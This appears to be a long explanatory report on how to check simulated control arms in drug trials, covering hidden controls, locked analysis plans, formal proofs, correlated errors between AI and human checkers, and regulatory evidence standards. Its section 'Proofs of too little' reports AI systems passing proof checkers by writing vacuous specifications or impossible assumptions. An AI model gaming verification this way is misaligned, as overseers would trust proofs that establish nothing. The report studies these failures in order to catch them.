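Negative controls are more valuable for detecting confounding, which most of the other checks cannot detect. If doctors chose fitter patients for the treatment, those patients should also die less often from unrelated causes. Comparing deaths from unrelated causes might have given an early warning about the breast cancer transplants.

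### A real control arm kept hidden

A completed randomised trial can supply the control arm for a sealed test like the one described earlier, as long as an independent party withholds the outcomes from the modeller.

The result of the check depends on the date from which the independent party counts survival. The modeller's program predicts that 55% of controls will survive 12 months. If the real controls also joined six months after diagnosis and the independent party counts 12 months from randomisation, 55% of them will be alive and the prediction will appear perfect. The match is a coincidence that arises because, when the death rate is constant, patients are as likely to survive 12 months from diagnosis as 12 months from a later date. The control figure is therefore correct for survival counted from one date, but the program compares it with treated patients' survival counted from another.

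A better test runs the hidden controls through the whole program in place of the treated patients. Neither group has had the drug, so the program should find no difference. Instead, it reports 74% for the trial's controls and 55% for the registry's, which exposes the fault. With 50 hidden controls, the test would have an 86% chance of finding this 19-point gap statistically significant, but it would usually miss an error of 5 points.

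This test can also reveal faults no one has thought of, such as a difference in care between the trial and the registry, because it compares against real patients. But it covers only the trial that supplied those patients, and another trial may recruit in other hospitals or later years.

### A plan locked before outcomes are seen

A sponsor can deposit the plan, the code and the pass marks for every check with an outside party before anyone sees the outcomes. A digital fingerprint, a short string calculated from the files, will show whether anyone later changed even one character.

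Locking the analysis in advance prevents anyone from choosing among runs, time points or control groups after seeing which one favours the drug. With outside controls, the outcomes may already exist, so someone other than the modeller has to hold the outcome data and keep a log of every run. Locking does not catch the time-zero error. If the sponsor locks "survival from diagnosis", the program runs as specified and produces a false gain of 19 points.

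An earlier version of Koyun's benchmark is an innocent example of this problem. Koyun chose its reliability thresholds on the same trials used to evaluate them, so the benchmark was certain to meet any target. Koyun also could not reproduce two of that version's tables from the surviving code, which is a reason to lock the code and software versions along with the plan.

### Which check catches which error

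"Plan" in the second column means that the wrong time zero is in the plan as well as the code.

| Check | Wrong time zero in the plan | Code departs from the plan | Unrecorded differences between patients | Best of many runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written trial specification | Yes, if it lists dates by group | No | No | No |
| Independent reprogramming | No | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| Simulated data, zero effect | Yes, if the data include the delay | Often | No | No |
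| Simulation-based calibration | No | Often, in fitting code | No | No |
| Swapping arms, changing units | No | Sometimes | No | No |
| Deaths by month | Yes | Sometimes | No | No |
| Negative-control outcome | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Hidden control arm | Yes, if run through the whole program | Often | Yes, if large | Often |
| Locked plan and run log | No | No | No | Yes |

The checks that catch the error in the plan all use a fact about how patients reached the trial. Independent reprogramming and simulation-based calibration are more elaborate than a table of deaths by month, but neither tests the plan's assumption about this. A sponsor who ran only those two could pass both and still be wrong by 19 points.

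### What a formal proof adds

A formal proof covers every input to a program, while testing covers only some. A programmer states in a mathematical language what the program must do, and a small, trusted piece of software called a proof checker confirms each step of the argument that the program does it. Because the checker tests the logic itself, it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how persuasively they explain it, which is useful when the programmer is an AI system.

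Until recently, proofs took too much work for most software. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites seL4, the core of an operating system, whose roughly 8,700 lines of code took experts years to verify. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

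Developers had already written small test programs that feed random data to these libraries to see whether they crash. For 239 of these programs, Claude proved that no input under 64 megabytes would cause a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of one kind of processor running Linux with a fixed amount of memory. They do not show that the libraries calculate correctly, so they would miss an error such as a survival program counting from the wrong date.

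Proofs can cover much richer properties. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues report in *AlphaProof Code* (2026) that Google DeepMind's agents proved key security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which the checker can verify unaided. The proof also depends on about 26,000 further lines that people have to trust, which describe the processor and define "secure". A human guided the agent that wrote the specifications.

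A specification for the cancer program might require its output to equal the share of patients alive 12 months after the date in the diagnosis column. Claude could probably write a valid proof that the program does this for every possible dataset, but the drug would still appear to save 19 patients in 100.

A different specification would catch the error, such as one requiring that no patient contribute follow-up time before joining a group. The program violates this rule, so no valid proof would exist, and the failed attempt to find one would point to the fault. Proof can guarantee that a program follows such a rule in every case, but someone has to think of the rule first, which requires knowing that registry patients and trial patients enter at different times.

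#### Proofs of too little

An AI system that writes both the specification and the proof can succeed by writing a specification that requires very little. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example. A program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the answer be at least zero. Given 5, 3 and 7, the program returns 0, and the proof checker still accepts the program.

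Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a published method for generating verified code, and ran it on a standard set of programming problems. The checker accepted 99.1% of the samples. Only 1.9% of the accepted samples included a condition on the result that referred to a defined specification, and 94.7% included no condition on the result. The 99.1% acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that the programs were correct. The lack of conditions does not show that the programs were wrong, because the method did not require them.

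The same researchers' system requires every proof to refer to a specification. On two sets of problems, 11% and 15% of the proved programs still failed hidden tests. Some of these failures may come from translation or the tests, but the most likely cause seems to be a specification that misses the requirement.

An impossible assumption can make a false statement provable. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells formal verification, describe an AI system that had to formalise an incorrect algebraic argument starting from 3^x = 5. The system declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies the equation, so any conclusion can be proved from it, including the wrong one. A trial program could have the same defect if, for example, a theorem stated that the estimate is unbiased whenever all patients join at diagnosis. The theorem would be true but would not apply to patients who joined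 six months later.

A human reviewer therefore needs to read the specification and its assumptions, which are usually much shorter than the proof. The reviewer can also give the specification a few deliberately wrong answers to see whether it rejects them, or check whether the real dataset satisfies every assumption. Tolmach and Klaus recommend running the formal model and the actual program on the same inputs, which exposes some of the errors an AI system made in translating the program.

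### Do AI checkers share the modeller's blind spots?

AI review is the cheapest check, and it can find faults that conventional tools miss. Software with a logic bug, such as the wrong time zero, runs but breaks an unwritten rule about how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for. The paper compares four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. However, a second model may have learned from much the same text as the first and may make the same mistakes.

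#### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers faced this problem in the 1970s and 1980s, when some of them proposed writing several versions of a critical program and using the output that the majority produced. If each version fails in one case in 1,000 and the failures are independent, two given versions will both fail in only one case in a million.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a system that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 test cases, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program.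 Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But some cases caused as many as eight programs to fail. Two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the million cases. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

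The students had not copied each other. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the task were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. People who work separately can make errors in the same place because that part of the problem is hard. Advocates of the method criticized the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of inaccuracy.

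In 2026 Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the study with coding agents from five vendors, which wrote 69 programs from the original specification. Shape of Code gives the number of cases in which two or more programs failed together:

| Programs | Expected if independent | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

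The AI programs failed together less often than the students' programs, but in two of the three languages they did so about 70 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, compared with ten times for the students. The nearly identical counts in the three languages suggest that a few misunderstandings of the task recurred in all of them. If so, changing the programming language would do little to make a check independent.

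A rate of 1,255 cases in a million is still low, so a second program is an excellent way to find coding slips. But all these programs started from a specification that earlier users had debugged. If it had contained a mistake, every program that followed it correctly would have been wrong.

#### Errors shared between language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the multiple-choice answers of several hundred models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On a second leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. After adjusting for other features, models from the same company agreed more, but only by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. Switching to another vendor's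 model may therefore bring less independence than a sponsor expects.

More accurate models also had more of their wrong answers in common. Faulty answer keys may explain some of this, since good models will agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. But the finding is still a reason not to assume that better models will make AI review more independent. Kim and colleagues also had models grade each other's answers. The graders overrated weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too.

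Forecasting gives a similar picture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. Among people, correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 are typical. If n forecasters have equally large errors with a correlation of ρ, their average is as good as that of a smaller number of independent forecasters:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

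With a correlation of 0.77, the three models count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2 independent forecasters. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 would count as 2.1. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the figure above 1/0.77, or about 1.3. The calculation probably exaggerates the models' shared blind spots, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The models are also older ones.

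Adding AI checkers does little to catch faults that come from a misconception they all share. Suppose that 100 analyses each contain a fault and that one checker misses 20 of them. A second, independent checker with the same skill would miss a fifth of those 20, leaving four. But suppose that 15 of the 20 come from a misconception that both checkers share, such as the belief that survival in cancer always runs from diagnosis. The second checker then catches four of the other five, leaving 16. A third and a fourth checker with the same misconception would still miss at least 15.

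The objection therefore largely holds for specification errors but is much weaker for coding slips. It also applies more to some checks than to others. A proof checker does not use beliefs about cancer to verify a proof, and survival in a hidden control arm does not depend on what any model learned from text.

### What independence requires and what it costs

Using another model, or even another person, is not enough if they start from the same plan. Knight and Leveson kept their programmers apart and still got shared failures. Independence comes mostly from giving each checker different information and withholding the modeller's answer:

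| Task | Who should do it | What they should not see first | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial specification | A person who knows the disease and how patients enter the registry and the trial | The modeller's plan | Expert time |
| Second program | Another programmer or model | The modeller's code and explanation | Resolving differences |
| Zero-effect data | Someone other than the modeller | The modeller's own test data | Programming and computing |
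| Hidden control arm | An outside party that holds the outcomes | Nothing, but the modeller must not see the outcomes | Randomised patients |

When two analyses disagree, a sponsor can stop until someone explains the difference. Knight and Leveson describe a similar rule in a Swedish railway system, where two programs controlled the signals and the lights turned red if the programs disagreed. Letting several AI analyses vote is riskier, because a mistake shared by most of them will win the vote.

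A sponsor cannot prove that its checkers are independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no practical experiment could establish independence for software with extremely low failure rates. Trial analysis does not need such low rates, so a rougher measurement is useful. The sponsor can plant known faults in copies of the program and see which checkers find them. Suppose two checkers each miss 10 of 50 planted faults. If their misses were unrelated, they would share about two. If they share eight, the second checker adds little. The planted faults must include specification errors, or the exercise will measure only how well the checkers find slips.

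AI has reduced the work needed for some checks more than others. The students in the 1986 experiment averaged about 48 hours each on reading, design and debugging, so five versions of a program took about five times as much work as one. A coding agent can now produce a second version, and thousands of simulated trials, with much less human work. The dates in the first table need a knowledgeable person's attention, but probably not much of it, and a table of deaths by month takes a few lines of code.

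Checks still take a lot of human work when someone has to decide what is correct. After repairing the pairing rules in the benchmark of registered trials, Koyun audited all 125 new or changed contrasts in the test set individually and removed eight by hand. The hidden control arm takes the most resources, because it needs patients who agreed to randomisation. A sponsor with no randomised controls of its own can use a finished trial in the same disease. That tests the program and the registry on real people, but not on the patients, hospitals and years of the new trial.

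## How much evidence should be enough before a simulation replaces human data?

A simulated control arm can pass every check described above and still be wrong by an amount that nobody can measure in the new trial. Deciding how much of that uncertainty to accept is partly a value judgment, because different mistakes harm different people.

### What each mistake costs

Suppose 2,000 people a year develop a certain cancer. A sponsor gives a new drug to 60 of them, and 45% respond (their tumours shrink). A simulator predicts that 25% would have responded to existing treatment. If the 20-point gain is real, each year's delay in approving the drug means 400 fewer patients respond (2,000 × 0.20). If the drug is no better than existing treatment, approving it would expose 2,000 people a year to any side effects it has, with no added benefit.

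In a randomised trial with 60 controls, there are also patients who lose out if the drug works, because about 12 of the controls miss a response they would have had on it. That is far fewer than 400, but they are volunteers who joined the trial hoping to get the drug.

The US system of accelerated approval shows the first two costs on a large scale. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) studied 90 uses of cancer drugs approved this way between 2012 and 2020. About 179,000 people on Medicare, the US insurance programme for older adults, received the drugs early. About 17% of them took a drug for a use that was later withdrawn, and only 45% took one that had lengthened survival in trials. Early access gained an estimated 76,000 years of life, two thirds of them from three uses. It cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000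 per year of life gained.

*Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites a higher estimate of 263,000 years of life across 911,000 patients. It also reports Merck's view that the pathway brought pembrolizumab to patients about three years sooner. None of these figures is about simulated controls, which have no comparable record yet.

### Randomise wherever possible

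Yang and colleagues, two of whom work for Pfizer and Amgen, want sponsors to keep at least a small randomised control arm. They would currently treat results from fully generated controls as exploratory, not even as supporting evidence. Their main reason is that a generator passes on any unmeasured confounding in its training data.

Burger, Gerlinger and colleagues (2022), in *The use of external controls*, take a similar view of controls drawn from real patients outside the trial. The group includes statisticians from Roche, Bayer, Boehringer Ingelheim, several universities and the Norwegian medicines agency. They see external controls as useful context when nobody can run a randomised trial, but expect randomised trials to remain the standard for proving that a drug works. They also warn that statisticians who insist on randomisation without giving reasons will be left out of the discussion.

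A single-arm trial may attract people who would have refused a trial with a placebo group, and those people may respond differently to the drug. A simulator trained on the control groups of past trials may have little data on patients like them.

### Scale the standard to the risk

Jingyuan Yang (2026), in *Digital Twins for Clinical Development*, supports the approach of M15 and the FDA's draft on AI, in which the evidence required depends more on model influence and the consequence of a mistake than on how much data the model generates. Yang, who works at the drug company AbbVie, rates the replacement of controls in a regulatory submission high on both counts, so a standard scaled to risk requires nearly as much evidence here as the first position does. The two positions differ more over planning and internal decisions, where Yang would let companies use models now and "earn trust use by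 use". Those low-risk uses could also produce the track record that a riskier use needs, if companies compare each prediction with what happened.

### More latitude for rare diseases

The FDA's June 2026 draft on evidence of effectiveness allows some use of external controls. According to King & Spalding's *FDA Signals Greater Flexibility for Single-Trial Drug Approvals* (2026), the agency requires a well-defined natural course of disease, similar patients and care, and comparable measurement of outcomes. The effect must also be large enough that bias alone is unlikely to explain it. In rare or life-threatening diseases, the agency may accept more uncertainty, although the legal standard stays the same.

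Practice has roughly followed this pattern. *A Framework for the Use and Likelihood of Regulatory Acceptance* reviewed non-cancer drugs that US and European regulators had first approved on single-arm trials, and found that most were for rare, serious diseases with few treatments. BioSpace reports that in August 2025 the FDA told Rezolute it did not need a placebo-controlled trial of its drug for low blood sugar caused by tumours, and that an open-label study of as few as 16 patients could be enough.

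Sponsors complain that such flexibility is unpredictable. Linda Marbán, who runs Capricor, told BioSpace that the encouragement from the agency's leaders "doesn't seem to be translating down well into the review staff". Bertolini and colleagues at Unlearn.AI would allow models even when outside patients are not comparable with those in the trial. The sponsor would add an explicit assumption, such as the size of the placebo response, and test it against other studies. This makes the assumption visible, but any error in it would carry into the result.

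Patient groups helped create accelerated approval. In 1988, AIDS campaigners from ACT UP protested at the FDA's headquarters for quicker access to experimental drugs, and accelerated approval followed in 1992. But not all patients want a lower standard of evidence. In 1994, the Treatment Action Group, founded by former ACT UP members, opposed accelerated approval of the HIV drug saquinavir and asked for a large trial instead.

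*Revolutionizing Clinical Trials (2025)*, a manifesto for AI in drug development, makes the most permissive proposal. It would let a digital twin replace the second large trial that regulators have traditionally wanted, and claims that this offers "the same validation value". That seems wrong, because a twin that learned the drug's effect from the first trial will reproduce that effect even if it was a fluke. In May 2025 the British government's science department said that using AI-generated data in place of a placebo group could make trials quicker and cheaper, according to Informa Connect's *UK backs AI-generated placebo groups to speed drug trials* (2025).

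### What payers need to know

A regulator mainly asks whether a drug's benefits outweigh its harms. A body that decides whether to pay for the drug also needs to know how much better it is than the treatment it would replace. Suppose the cancer drug costs $100,000 more per patient than existing treatment. If it raises the response rate by 20 percentage points, each additional response costs $500,000. With a gain of 5 points, the drug still works, but each additional response costs $2 million.

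Burger and colleagues note that, for this reason, a single-arm result that satisfies a regulator may not satisfy a payer. European assessments need a comparison with current standard care, and according to *Challenges and Potential Solutions to Advance Global Cancer Drug Development*, building an external control arm for this purpose could take more work than a randomised trial. Kloc, Toumi and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Clinical Assessment in the EU HTA Regulation*, found that 16% of the French assessments published between 2019 and 2024 concerned products supported by single-arm trials.

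NICE, which advises the health service in England on what to fund, says in *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting* that companies should use AI methods only where they have demonstrable value. Its background paper, *How this position statement was developed*, lists AI-generated external control arms as a possible use when a placebo arm would be unethical. Neither document gives a numerical limit on error.

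American insurers often respond to weak evidence by restricting access. In interviews for Kaltenboeck and colleagues' earlier report, manufacturers and patients called these restrictions unfair delays, while payers objected to high prices for uncertain benefits.

### How large an error would overturn the result?

A tipping-point analysis finds the smallest error that would change a study's conclusion. In the cancer example, the first step is to calculate the random error in the treated patients' response rate:

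standard error = √(0.45 × 0.55 / 60) = 0.0642, or 6.42 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 × 6.42 = 12.6 points either way. If the simulated 25% is exactly right, the gain is 20 points, with an interval from 7.4 to 32.6. The lower end reaches zero when the true control rate is 7.4 points higher than simulated:

| True control response rate | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20 points | 7 to 33 |
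| 30% | 15 points | 2 to 28 |
| 32.4% | 12.6 points | 0 to 25 |
| 35% | 10 points | −3 to 23 |

*A comparison of methods for estimating the average treatment effect (2024)* advises sponsors to plan a sensitivity analysis when they design the trial. Otherwise they could choose the range of errors to test after seeing which errors would change the result.

The same paper suggests the E-value as an alternative. It measures how strong an unrecorded difference between the groups would have to be to explain the result. Responses were 1.8 times as common on the drug (45/25), which gives:

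E-value = 1.8 + √(1.8 × 0.8) = 3.0

To explain away the whole effect, a hidden characteristic would have to be roughly three times as common among the trial's patients as among the controls, and also triple the chance of a response. A factor of about 1.9 would be enough to remove only the statistical significance. The E-value covers confounding but not other faults, such as doctors measuring tumours differently in the two groups.

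Neither method shows whether an error of that size is likely. A sponsor may consider a 7-point error implausible while a reviewer considers it ordinary, and they cannot use the trial's data to resolve the disagreement because the trial has no controls.

### Using the simulator's track record

Past tests on control arms whose results were withheld from the simulator can help estimate how often it will make a harmful error. Suppose it predicted the response rates of many such arms, and its errors averaged zero with a standard deviation of 8 points. An error of 7.4 points or more in the harmful direction would then occur about 18% of the time, which is too often to ignore.

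The next step is to add this uncertainty to the random error in the treated group. The two are independent, so their squares add:

total standard error = √(6.42² + 8²) ≈ 10.26 points

95% interval = 20 ± 1.96 × 10.26, or about 0 to 40 points

The result is not significant, but it would have been with 28 responders instead of 27. A sponsor who ignored the simulator's errors would find a false benefit in more than 10% of trials of ineffective drugs, instead of the usual 2.5%.

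An error of 8 points also has an equivalent in patients. The control rate would be just as uncertain if it came from about 29 randomised controls:

0.25 × 0.75 / 0.08² ≈ 29

A sponsor who can recruit 30 controls would get the same precision without having to trust the simulator.

The calculation assumes that the error in this trial comes from the same distribution as the earlier errors. A new standard treatment or a different kind of hospital could break that assumption. With Koyun's simulator, described earlier, a cut-off meant to hold the average error to 8 points allowed an average of 10 on later trials. If the standard deviation here grew in the same proportion, the interval would run from −3 to 43.

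The number of past tests also matters. With only ten, an observed standard deviation of 8 points is compatible with a true value anywhere from 5.5 to 14.6. The analyst should also remove the random error in the past control arms. If each arm had 100 patients and a response rate near 25%, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 4.3 points, so the simulator's own error would have a standard deviation of 6.7. The interval would then run from 2 to 38, and the drug would pass. Because this correction can decide the outcome, the sponsor and regulator need to agree on it before the trial.

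### Turning the record into a pass mark

The calculation also works backwards, from the gain a sponsor expects to the largest error it can afford:

largest error SD = √((gain / 1.96)² − standard error²)

For a gain of 20 points, that is about 7.9. But a simulator that only just met this limit would leave the trial with a 50% chance of success, because half of all trials would find a gain smaller than the true one. For the conventional 80% chance, the sponsor replaces 1.96 with 2.80. With 60 treated patients and a control rate of 25%, the limits are:

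| True response rate on the drug | Gain | Limit for a 50% chance of success | Limit for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 15 points | 4.3 points | None low enough |
| 45% | 20 points | 7.9 points | 3.1 points |
| 55% | 30 points | 13.9 points | 8.6 points |
| 65% | 40 points | 19.5 points | 12.9 points |

"None low enough" means even a perfect simulator would not help, because 60 treated patients are too few. Enrolling more patients would relax the limits, but only up to a point. For the 20-point gain, no number of treated patients gives an 80% chance of success if the standard deviation of the simulator's errors is above 7.1.

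The table quantifies the argument for accepting a less accurate simulator when a drug's effect is larger. If a drug raises the response rate by 40 points, the simulator can be four times as inaccurate as it could be for a drug that raises the rate by 20. The FDA's condition about large effects follows the same logic but doesn't include a number.

### Published criteria with numbers

In 2021, Incerti, Bretscher and colleagues at Roche and its subsidiary Genentech published a method much like this one for survival, in *A meta-analytic framework to adjust for bias in external control studies*. They made 14 comparisons between controls in Roche's lung cancer trials and matched patients from US health records. Most of these trials were also in the 2020 lung cancer study described earlier.

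On average, the trials' controls died at 0.907 times the rate of the matched outside patients. Outside controls would therefore have made most drugs look slightly better than they were. The ratio ranged from 0.54 to 1.59, partly by chance.

The researchers then imagined a new single-arm trial in which treated patients died at 0.70 times the rate of outside controls. Correcting for the average bias raised this ratio to 0.77. They also widened the interval to allow for variation between trials, as in the cancer example. The published figures imply that the interval went from about 0.52–0.94 to about 0.53–1.13, so a significant benefit became non-significant.

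Incerti and colleagues left out each of the 14 comparisons in turn and predicted it from the other 13. The corrected predictions were about right on average, but much of the variation between trials came from one unusual trial. Removing it reduced the standard deviation between trials (on a logarithmic scale) from 0.114 to 0.061. Anyone who chooses which past trials count could therefore change the pass mark substantially. They acknowledge that it is not obvious how similar the past trials must be.

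Burger and colleagues describe a simpler criterion, threshold crossing. The sponsor uses outside data to set a response rate in advance, and the drug must beat it. In cancer the threshold is often 20%, because tumours rarely shrink untreated. That would be too low here, because existing treatment achieves about 25%. A cautious sponsor could add the simulator's full 95% margin and set the threshold at 25 + 1.96 × 8 ≈ 41%. At least 32 of the 60 patients would then have to respond for the lower end of the drug's interval to exceed the threshold, compared with 28 under the track-record method. Threshold crossing is stricter because it assumes that both errors go against the drug at once. It is also easier to explain and harder to adjust afterwards.

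With all these methods, people must still use judgment to set one number, the false-positive rate that society will accept, but they can see the consequences of that choice before the trial starts.

### Who has to prove what?

US law requires the sponsor to prove that a drug works. Sponsors who use external controls often argue as if the FDA had to identify a specific bias, and reviewers often answer that the sponsor has not ruled one out. A trial without its own control group cannot measure its own bias, so the side with the burden of proof will usually lose.

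Requiring a track record gives the sponsor a standard to meet, but rare diseases, which have the strongest case for leniency, have the fewest past control arms. In simulations with as few as four past studies, Incerti and colleagues' intervals were wide enough to contain the true effect more than the intended 95% of the time. A short record therefore need not lead to more false approvals, but it makes a moderately effective drug harder to approve. For a disease with almost no past trials, regulators must either require a very large effect or accept a bias of unknown size.

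### Is confirmation after approval a safeguard?

Supporters of early approval argue that a later trial will catch any mistake. That works only if the trial finishes and someone acts on the result. Three counts of accelerated approvals show how often trials ran late:

| What was counted | Late |
|---|---|
| Follow-up trials completed or due by September 2021 | 54 of 100 |
| Drugs with unfinished trials, 2022 | 35 of 104 |
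| Cancer drugs approved on single-arm trials and still unconfirmed, 2025 | 18 of 67 |

The first count comes from a study reported by HCPLive. The second comes from the US health department's inspector general, as cited by Kaltenboeck and colleagues, and the third from *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*. The falling share may not be a trend, because the second and third counts include trials that were not due yet. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that 93% of the first study's trials for diseases other than cancer were late.

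The inspector general, quoted in another RAPS article, explains the delay by saying that a company already selling a drug has little reason to hurry, and patients who can get the drug have little reason to join a trial. A long delay can also be a sign that a drug is less beneficial, since *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that the most beneficial cancer drugs tended to finish their trials soonest.

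When confirmation fails, withdrawal is slow. The comparison of single-arm approvals found 23 US cancer approvals that had been withdrawn, after an average of five years. In the cancer example, a five-year delay would mean 10,000 patients on a useless drug. The median response rate in the original trials of those 23 was 24%, but one reached 66%, so a high early response rate did not guarantee that an approval would last. Even a completed confirmatory trial does not always establish whether a drug helps patients. Naci and colleagues note that more than half of accelerated approvals relied on an indirect measure, such as tumour shrinkage, in the confirmatory trial as well.

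Congress tightened the rules in 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval, companies must report progress every 180 days, and the agency can withdraw a drug faster. These changes may be helping. Dardouri and DiStefano, in *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, found 24 overdue requirements at the start of 2026. Half were less than about five months late, but seven were more than a year late.

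These rules apply only to accelerated approval. Studies required after an ordinary approval can also fall behind schedule. The FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, in 2021 on condition that its maker run a safety study of 300 patients. By autumn 2025 the study had enrolled 21, according to *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026). Meanwhile, the FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage possibly or probably caused by the drug.

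A drug approved on simulated controls would need a confirmatory trial with real controls, since a second trial that used the same simulator could repeat the same error. If that trial has to be randomised and already recruiting at the time of approval, then a randomised trial was feasible, and the sponsor could no longer justify the simulation by claiming otherwise. The simulation would still have given patients earlier access.
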